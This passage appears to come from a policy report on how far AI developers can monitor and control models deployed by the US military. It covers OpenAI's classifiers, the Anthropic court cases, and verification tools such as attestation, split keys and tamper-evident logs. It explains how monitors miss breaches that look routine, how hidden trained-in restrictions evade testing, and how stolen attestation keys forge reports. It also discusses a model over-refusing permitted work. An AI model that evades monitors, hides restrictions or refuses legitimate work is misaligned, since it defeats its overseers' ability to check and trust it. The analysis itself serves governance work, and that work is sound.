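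The surveillance wording changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They also specified that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data, such as phone location records bought from a broker. This closed a gap, because the Department regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, according to Warren's letter. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency cannot use OpenAI's services under the agreement. Altman said they would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

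The meaning of "intentionally" is still unclear in many cases. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the answer includes forty Americans. The analyst meant to follow the dealer, so the search may be allowed even if she knew that Americans would turn up. The published text does not specify whether this knowledge counts as intention, or whose intention matters when a commander orders a search, an analyst runs it and a software agent widens it. Anthropic had raised this problem in its own negotiations, warning that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the court. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Department's AI contracts allow incidental surveillance.

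Without the word, the Department could be in breach whenever an American appeared by accident in foreign data, and the tool would be of little use for foreign intelligence. A limit on what analysts may keep and search afterwards would handle these accidental cases better than a test of their intent.

### What OpenAI's classifiers could verify

OpenAI says its set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This can only mean independently of the Department, because OpenAI would be doing the checking. The claim was also a forecast, since thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reported after the signing that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for the classified networks.

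Some breaches would be plain from the text of a request, but others depend on where data came from or how people use an answer, which is information a classifier doesn't have. The examples in the table are invented.

| Red line | A breach that a classifier could recognise | A breach that looks like ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | A request to track everyone who attended a protest in Chicago | Code that matches two lists of phone identifiers, whose owners happen to be Americans |
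| Directing autonomous weapons | An instruction to pick targets and fire without asking anyone | A ranked list of targets that another program acts on with no human review |
| High-stakes automated decisions | A request to reject detainees' appeals automatically | A score for each appeal, which officials adopt without opening the file |

OpenAI's engineers could supply some of the missing context, since someone who works beside a targeting team may know whether anyone reviews its lists. But their job is to make the system useful to that team, and the Department decides which rooms they can enter and which files they can see. Classifiers that examine many requests together could also detect patterns that no single request reveals, if the contract lets OpenAI keep the logs long enough.

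OpenAI argues that a model supplied only through the cloud cannot power autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on an edge device. That holds for a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link. It is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the choice to simpler software on the weapon. Protection would then depend on the contract and the classifiers, not on where the model runs.

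Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose a military network sends 10 million requests a month, of which 100 cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would raise about 10,090 alerts, and only 90 of them, fewer than 1%, would be real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, roughly a month's full-time work for five people. OpenAI could afford that many reviewers, but they would need clearance and enough context to judge each case. Blocking every flagged request automatically would need no reviewers, but it would wrongly refuse about 10,000 requests a month, and the Department had already shown that it disliked refusals.

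The 90% detection rate in this example is a high estimate for breaches of the kind in the right-hand column. If the classifier caught one in ten of those, a month with 100 of them would produce ten real alerts among about 10,000 false ones, and reviewers without context might dismiss all ten. OpenAI would then see no confirmed breaches, just as it would if the Department had kept to the contract. To claim that it can verify compliance, OpenAI would need to know how often its classifiers catch breaches planted as a test, and it has published no such figure.

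Outsiders have little evidence with which to check the claim. Warren wrote in July that the Department had told Congress nothing about its AI contracts except that they allow lawful operational use on classified systems. Poulson explains that most of the contracts are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and so do not have to appear in the government's public spending database. The Department can inspect the system, but it is the party that OpenAI promises to watch. Signed records from the machines (attestation) or samples of the logs might let an outsider check part of the claim without reading secrets, but OpenAI mentions neither in its announcement.

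### The charge of "safety theater"

Amodei's criticism was much blunter. The August court order describes an article in The Information that claimed to publish a memo he had sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February. In it he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and said that much of their messaging was "just straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor's new contract, hours after the Department had said it would cut ties with his own company, so he was hardly neutral. The court described the memo because the government had cited it against Anthropic, and was not asked to assess OpenAI's filters.

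OpenAI published its post before the memo became public, but the post addresses the same issues. It says that other AI companies reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack and will not deploy without one. The court's findings favour OpenAI in this comparison, because the monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything and Anthropic could not read its scores. A working filter would give OpenAI more control than Anthropic had, even if it caught only crude misuse.

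Asked whether the Department could use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI says it is "confident that this cannot happen". But a filter that is far better than none can still miss the breaches a careful military unit would be most likely to commit. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the close work between the companies and the Department "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits". OpenAI's spokesman answered that its red lines are in the signed agreement. That may well be true, but it does not show that OpenAI would notice a breach.

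On the published evidence, OpenAI can probably block obvious misuse and cut off its service, because it runs the software and the models stay in the cloud. But it has not shown that it can verify compliance with all three red lines.

### Terms at Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's agreement of April 2026 also allows all lawful uses, but Google reportedly promised to adjust its filters at the government's request, which would leave it with less control than OpenAI claims to have. Some requests might be harmless, such as loosening a filter that stops army doctors from asking about nerve agents. But if Google has no right to refuse the others, its filters restrict the Department only until the Department asks for them to be changed.

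The agreement's wording on surveillance and weapons is weaker too. According to PYMNTS, it describes mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, as purposes the system is not meant for and "should not be used for". Contracts normally create a duty with "shall" or "will not", as OpenAI's does. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the agreement's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reports. Google's public statement, quoted by 9to5Google, says the company remains committed to a "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight, wording that does not claim any power to stop them. Neither party has published the contract, so all these details of it come from The Information's reporting.

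Even less is known about xAI, which reached an agreement on classified systems in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's. The terms may be similar only in their standard of lawful use, because Google and OpenAI differ over who controls the filters. The documents The Intercept obtained contain no oversight section for xAI or Google, but one may exist, because the government had not yet released the papers on their classified networks.

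On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The eight are SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle mainly hosts other companies' software, while Reflection is a start-up that had not publicly released a model when Warren asked why the Department had chosen it. The same phrase therefore applies to companies with very different means of stopping a military use of their technology.

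Warren asked for the full contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether the terms were the same for all eight suppliers, and whether the Department had offered any of them narrower terms that it did not offer Anthropic. The answers would help show whether a developer was unable to keep control of its model or chose not to. If every supplier got the same take-it-or-leave-it contract, a developer that wanted the work had little room to keep control. But if OpenAI kept its filters because it asked to, Google could have asked as well.

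Cutting off access can also achieve less when the customer has other suppliers. The Department says it wants several so that no vendor can lock it in. In Burnat and Davidson's model, easier switching helps a customer discipline its supplier. Here it also makes it harder for a supplier to discipline the customer, because a unit that loses OpenAI's service for crossing a red line could send the same requests to a model with looser filters, much as Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

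If every developer had the same terms, a military customer would gain less by switching developers when one refuses a request. OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Two months later, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, so either the Department did not offer Google those terms or Google did not insist on them.

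## The court test of Anthropic's control over Claude at the Pentagon

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's control over a model after delivery comes from the developer or its customer, and both usually want the deal to look good. Anthropic and the Department of War, however, contradicted each other in court. Their dispute produced sworn evidence about what a developer could do to a model that the military was already using, and two rulings that seem to conflict on that question.

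### From a contract dispute to two lawsuits

Relations were good at first. The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Department treated neither ban as a security problem.

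In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated for the Department, traded draft clauses by email for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

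Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic publicly rejected his three-day ultimatum on 26 February, and the next day Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they were cutting the company off. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

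| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
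| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in the Department's supply of AI during an active military conflict.

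### What each side claimed

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision. The table compares his main claims with Anthropic's answers, most of which its staff gave under oath.

| Question | Michael's memorandum | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic switch Claude off during an operation? | It could "attempt to disable" the model | It cannot access or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it |
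| Could it change how Claude behaves? | It could alter the model in mid-operation, and its new data could make Claude "drift" | A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic can only offer a replacement |
| Could it see or reach into the Department's use? | The model could contain hidden "backdoors" | It has no such access and cannot see the Department's prompts |
| Did it want a say in operations? | It demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" | The Department makes military decisions, and Anthropic never objected to a particular operation |

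The talk of back doors raised the question of whether Anthropic had a "kill switch", a way to disable Claude remotely. Neither Michael's memorandum nor the rest of the government's file described one.

### The evidence in the August ruling

Lin decided the California case at summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter. She worked from sworn declarations and the administrative record, the government's file on its decision.

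Anthropic's central technical point was that a deployed Claude model is static. It can't degrade by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches an app. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it. This answers Michael's claim about drift, because new data from Anthropic could affect Claude only if the Department installed a new model.

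When the Department and its cloud providers test a new version of Claude, they give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback. Michael had warned of hidden biases, but the government's file contained no discussion of these tests or of why they would miss such biases.

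The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov has only its risk-scoring monitor, so no software outside the model enforced the two bans.

Michael based his claim about an approval role on a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of Anthropic's bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in the chain of command beyond its usage policy. By Michael's own account, the call would have loosened a ban that otherwise had no exceptions.

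Suppose a commander wanted Claude to direct an armed drone without human approval, and Anthropic did not answer the phone. Using Claude anyway would breach the contract, but Claude would respond just as it would if Anthropic had agreed, because nothing in the software depended on the call. Anthropic would have the right to decide but no way to stop the commander. Michael still had a fair complaint, because an officer who obeys contracts would have had to wait for a company's answer in the middle of a battle.

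He also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The questioning was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. The government's file did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

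### The government's retreat

The government's lawyers gradually changed their accusation. At a hearing in March, one of them, Eric Hamilton, said the worry was that Anthropic, beyond raising concerns, "will manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. By the August ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. It had also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect.

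The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "in advance" of delivery to reflect the company's moral and policy views. Lin reasoned that a company willing to plant a secret restriction could do so whatever its contract allowed, so the danger would have been the same if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February. That danger therefore couldn't explain why the government punished Anthropic for refusing.

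The Department's behaviour also suggested that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as a product essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model, according to press reports that Anthropic gave the court.

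Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair process and that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. His objection has some force even if the supplier has no kill switch, since a commander may hesitate to rely on a tool whose supplier might sue over its use. But that is an ordinary contract problem, which the Department could have solved by buying from someone else, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

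### Why training Claude counted as manipulation

A month later the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority started from Anthropic's open statement that it trains Claude not to do certain things, such as help make biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

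Under § 4713, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to "otherwise manipulate" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's later petition. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated it, because the developer has arranged the model's design so as to control its function. Katsas added that Anthropic's manipulation was a "certainty" rather than just a risk, RedState reported.

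Anthropic replied that "manipulate" has a darker meaning here because the same sentence mentions sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority found no general requirement of bad motive in the statute, because people can manipulate things for good reasons as well as bad ones. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Katsas wrote that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

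The majority still had to find that the danger to the Department was real enough. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He cited Claude's past refusals of government users' requests and the dispute over the overseas operation. The refusals are weak support. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that Anthropic later resolved them. The one that the government stressed in California involved the commercial model at a health agency.

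None of this contradicts the California evidence about a kill switch. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government abandoned its claim in Washington too that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law she was applying required an adversary. The courts differed over why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that the Department excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential.

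### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Taken literally, the majority's definition covers every supplier that trains a model to refuse anything. It would also seem to cover the filters that OpenAI kept in its own agreement with the Department. Henderson objected that a contractor in a dispute would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. According to MeriTalk, she thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

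The statute requires the Secretary to determine in writing, before excluding a supplier, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These conditions would stop him from excluding every company whose model refuses something, if courts examine his reasons closely. Katsas and Rao seemed disinclined to do so at the hearing in May. They questioned whether the court could legally second-guess the decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", which is also true of its competitors.

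On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

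By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the § 4713 designation remains in force, and defence contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Department. A rehearing would address the statute's meaning and the fairness of the procedure. It is unlikely to produce new evidence about a kill switch, since neither side now says there is one.

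### Control before delivery and control during use

The two courts' accounts of Anthropic's control can both be true because they concern different times. Lin's findings are mostly about run-time control, the power to affect a model while someone is using it. The D.C. Circuit relied on training-time control, the power to shape a model's behavior before the customer receives the model.

Suppose Anthropic trains a version of Claude Gov in spring, the Department tests it in June, and an army command starts using it in July. In August Anthropic learns of an operation it dislikes. It can't alter or withdraw the version the command is using. It can train its next version to refuse that kind of work, but this takes time, and the Department will test that version too and can reject it and keep the old one.

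Anthropic still has substantial influence, because the Department can choose between versions of Claude but relies on Anthropic to make them. If the Department rejects every new version, it keeps its old model while other countries' armies get better ones, so the pressure to accept Anthropic's choices grows over several years. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes new versions as updates that Anthropic could in theory push. If the California evidence is right, that description is misleading, because Anthropic can't install them.

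The courts' descriptions come closest to conflicting on whether Anthropic can enforce its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic "is incapable of enforcing it technologically", while Katsas described the company as able to enforce such restrictions through training. Timing again explains part of the difference. The rest comes from limits on the information available to a model. Training can make Claude refuse an order to pick targets and fire without asking anyone. But whether drawing up a list of targets violates the ban on autonomous warfare depends on whether an officer will review the list an hour later, and training can't supply that information. A cautious model would refuse to draw up the list even if an officer was going to review it, which would block permitted work, and a compliant model would draw it up even if nobody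 was. Training is therefore an imprecise way to enforce this contract, although it could still stop a weapon from working when a commander needed it.

The Department's testing reduces the risk of a secret restriction but does not eliminate it. If a model refuses one targeting request in 100, a run of 500 independent test requests has a 99% chance of catching at least one refusal. If it refuses one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 5%. If a restriction applied only when a prompt named a particular country, tests that never named that country would not detect it. Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would plant such a restriction. Testing has the same limits for every other supplier of a black-box model, which is a reason to test all of them more thoroughly but a poor one for excluding only Anthropic.

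Anthropic's remaining power was to stop supplying new versions of Claude. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treated this freedom as mutual, accepting that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The government was less willing to let Anthropic leave. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth ordered it to keep providing its services for up to six months.

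### How far to trust the sworn evidence

Anthropic had a strong motive to say that it could not interfere, because it feared that the designations would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. But a false statement would have been risky. Its staff were speaking under oath about computers that the Department ran, and the Department's engineers could have looked for a remote connection. Finding one would have destroyed Anthropic's case. The statements therefore carry more weight than a blog post or press release would.

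The government's concession is the other reason to believe them, but it may be weaker evidence than it appears. Nothing in Michael's memorandum suggests that he had asked engineers to look for a back door. His lawyers may have dropped the claim because they found nothing in the file to support it, rather than because anyone had searched the system and found no back door. Dropping it also did little harm to their case once they could argue that Anthropic might alter a model before delivery, a fear the majority in Washington accepted as reasonable.

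Both courts relied on written records and lawyers' arguments and did not inspect the technology. Neither sent an expert to trace a Claude Gov server's connections or to watch Anthropic try to shut down a model. When Lin called a fact undisputed, she meant that the government had offered no evidence against it. That standard is sound for settling a lawsuit, but an engineer certifying a weapon would want more evidence.

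The evidence covers only models that the Department had deployed on its own systems. Some defence contractors instead build Claude into their products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. If those requests go to servers that Anthropic runs, Anthropic can presumably cut them off. An army that depends on such a product might then lose Claude at a bad moment, even though Claude Gov has no back door.

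Within that scope, the evidence is good enough to accept that Anthropic had no ordinary way to switch off or change Claude during an operation. It is much less informative about hidden behaviour that a developer might train into a model, because the people who run the computers can't find such behaviour by looking for a connection.

### What Anthropic gave up

The facts showing that Anthropic had no kill switch also show that it couldn't police its own limits. Suppose an intelligence unit had used Claude Gov in 2025 to sort the phone locations of millions of Americans. Even if the monitor had rated every prompt as dangerous, Anthropic would have learned of the breach only if someone told it, such as a journalist, a whistleblower or one of the partner companies that offered Claude on their platforms. Those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, but they also wanted to keep the Department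 as a customer.

Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation is poor evidence that the Department respected the bans, because a company that can't see how its customer uses a model will seldom know of anything to object to. Anthropic had told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", yet it had supplied Claude for about a year without a way to check whether the Department was following them.

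The bans probably had some effect, though. Soldiers and officials often obey contract terms that software can't enforce, and government lawyers read the terms before approving a new use. The Department also spent months trying to remove two clauses that Anthropic couldn't enforce technically, which suggests it didn't plan to ignore them. But it may also have been fighting for the principle that no supplier gets a veto, or have feared that Anthropic would train the same limits into the next version of Claude.

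Anthropic could have sought more control, as OpenAI did when it kept its own filters. But the power to block forbidden requests would also have let Anthropic block legitimate ones, making it harder to deny Michael's charge that it could disrupt an operation. Letting a few cleared employees read samples of the logs would have carried less of that risk. They could have caught some breaches without being able to interfere with the model, but the Department would have had to share secret information with a company it would soon call hostile.

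## What technical proof can show about a deployment

The courts in the Anthropic case had to rely on statements from people with a stake in the outcome. Four technical tools could give an outsider evidence that depends less on such statements: a fingerprint of the model's weights, attestation by the hardware that runs it, a release key split among several parties, and a usage log that nobody can change without detection.

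### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. To fingerprint a model, an engineer runs the function on the file of weights and records the result. The same file always produces the same string, and it is practically impossible to find a different file that produces it too. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, so a developer can publish the string and keep the weights secret.

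Suppose testers fingerprint the model they evaluate in June, and an inspector fingerprints the file on an army server in August. If the fingerprints match, the army has the same weights that the testers examined.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and so does storing the same weights less precisely to save memory. The inspector can't tell from the strings whether someone compressed the model or retrained it to stop refusing requests. Even a match doesn't fully establish how a deployed model will behave, because the file doesn't contain the filters, standing instructions or connected tools that also affect its behavior. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) therefore identifies a deployment by a fingerprint of its whole configuration, including its prompts, tools and memory.

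The chips may also be using a different file from the one on the disk. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check which model produced an answer. The operator commits to a record of the calculations behind the answer, then reveals a few randomly chosen entries for the customer to check. This takes milliseconds, whereas conventional cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The method relies on the assumption that models which behave differently also calculate differently, so it is probably better at catching a substituted model than a slightly altered one.

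### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation links a fingerprint to a running machine. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each processor. When the machine starts, the processor fingerprints the software it loads. An outsider then sends the processor a random number, and it returns a signed report containing the fingerprints and that number, which shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. The outsider checks the signature against the chipmaker's public records and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

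The model usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that shields a computation even from the machine's owner. A cloud host can then show that it is running approved software without seeing the weights or the prompts. Microsoft already runs such a service on Azure, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). It publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from Nvidia's version of this environment at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

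Physical security is a bigger problem. SC Media reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix used a device made of cheap off-the-shelf electronics to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. The attack can also yield attestation keys that undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report of what software the machine is running. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the vulnerability.

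Because the attacker needs physical access to the computer's memory, a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre can feel somewhat safe if it trusts the guards. But an outsider checking an army has no such protection when the army keeps the machine on its own base, where its technicians can work on it for as long as they like.

### Release keys that no single party holds

A developer can encrypt a model's weights and split the decryption key among several parties. One standard method uses a straight line whose height at zero is the key. Each party receives one other point on the line. Two points determine the line, so any two parties can recover the key together, but one party alone cannot, because lines through a single point can have any height at zero.

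For example, if the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three shares are 10, 13 and 16. Someone with the first two shares can work out the rise of 3 and subtract it from 10 to get 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

The number of shares required to unlock the weights determines who can block their use. If a developer, an army and an outside body hold one share each and any two are enough, the developer and the army can unlock the weights without the outside body. Requiring all three gives the outside body a veto, but the model becomes unusable if any party loses its share.

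Splitting the key protects only the encrypted copy. The developer already had an unencrypted copy, and once the parties have decrypted the weights, anyone who can read the machine's memory can copy them and no longer needs the key. The parties should therefore release the key only to a protected environment that has passed attestation, which brings back the risk of a physical attack.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype. Launching a finished model is simpler, but it raises some of the same unanswered questions, such as who chooses the key-holders and what happens when one doesn't respond, which an army would want to know before a war.

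### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it. For each session, the system might record the time, the account, the model's fingerprint, and hashes of the prompt and answer instead of their text. It then hashes this record together with the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*record*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash and every hash after it change. An auditor who wrote down the hash of entry 1,000 last week will find that it no longer matches. She must keep her note where the operator can't change it, because an operator with the only copy of the log could recalculate every hash after the altered entry. An auditor also can't use the chain to detect sessions that the system never recorded or entries that were false from the start.

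Ordinary commercial records don't provide this kind of proof. Ansari (2026) examined the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business in *Beyond Training*. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can choose to have no data kept, so an auditor who arrives two months after a breach might find nothing. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, which lets their own systems detect changes but doesn't let an outsider independently verify where an answer came from.

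### A launch that needs an outside signature

These tools are more useful together. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a signing sequence that can combine them. The sequence is meant for actions by AI agents, such as prescribing a controlled drug or deploying new software, but the same steps would work for a human engineer who wants to launch a model. Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept.

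In this invented example, a developer wants to run a model whose fingerprint begins 9c4e on an army's Cluster 7. The launch requires signatures from the evaluators, the cluster's hardware and an outside key-holder.

1. The engineer submits the request to an authorisation server, which gives it a random identifier and lists the signatures it needs.
2. She collects the signatures. The evaluators sign a statement that model 9c4e passed their tests, the cluster's hardware signs an attestation report, and the key-holder signs her approval of 9c4e on Cluster 7. Each signature covers the statement, the signer's name, the identifier and an expiry time, so nobody can alter the statement or reuse it for another launch.
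3. The server checks every signature against a public key that the signer registered beforehand. It also checks that the identifiers match, that nothing has expired and that no signature is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the signed statements and refuses the launch unless the rule permits it.
4. If the rule permits the launch, the server issues a permission that is valid only for this model on this cluster, and the cluster uses it to obtain the decryption key. The server adds the signatures and its decision to a tamper-evident log.

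The engineer can't forge the evidence she carries because she doesn't have the signers' keys. Anyone with access to the log can repeat the checks later.

| Question | What the record shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the launch? | Someone signed with the outside key-holder's private key | A thief may have used the key, or she may have signed without reading |
| What did she approve? | Model 9c4e on Cluster 7, in a request with a fixed expiry time | The filters or tools may differ, if the fingerprint left them out |
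| Did the model pass its tests? | The evaluators signed a statement that it did | The tests may have been poor, or the statement false |
| Did the approved software run on Cluster 7? | The cluster's hardware produced a valid report | Someone may have forged the report with a stolen attestation key |

The record is good evidence of who exercised formal authority. If the key-holder later denies approving the launch, she has to explain how someone else got her key. The record is weaker evidence of real authority. A key-holder who approved 300 requests in a row, each within a minute, had the right to refuse but probably relied on what the engineers told her. The log would show this pattern if it included the times of requests and signatures.

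Whether the key-holder can stop a deployment depends on how long each approval lasts. If the cluster needs her signature only at launch, she can refuse the next model but can't stop one that is already running. If it needs a new signature every 24 hours, she can end the deployment within a day by not signing, though a broken connection could end it too. Hegseth, who refused to let suppliers hold a veto, would probably also object to an outsider holding one.

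The Department might more easily accept an outsider who can see approvals but not refuse them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement for chips that need a licence to keep running. The chips' owner issues its own licences, but only from a few known machines whose communications an inspector monitors. In the example, the army would approve its own launches and the outsider would know about each one.

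### How many sessions an auditor needs to see

A record of the launch reveals nothing about what people do with the model afterwards, so an auditor also has to look at how they use it. If a share *r* of sessions break a rule and she examines *n* sessions at random, her chance of seeing at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If a fraction *r* of sessions break the rule, the probability that *n* random sessions include no breach is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If one session in 10,000 breaks the rule, a sample needs about 30,000 random sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one breach. Reading them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

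If the auditor finds no breach in 30,000 sessions, she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. On a network with 10 million sessions a month, that could still mean hundreds of breaches.

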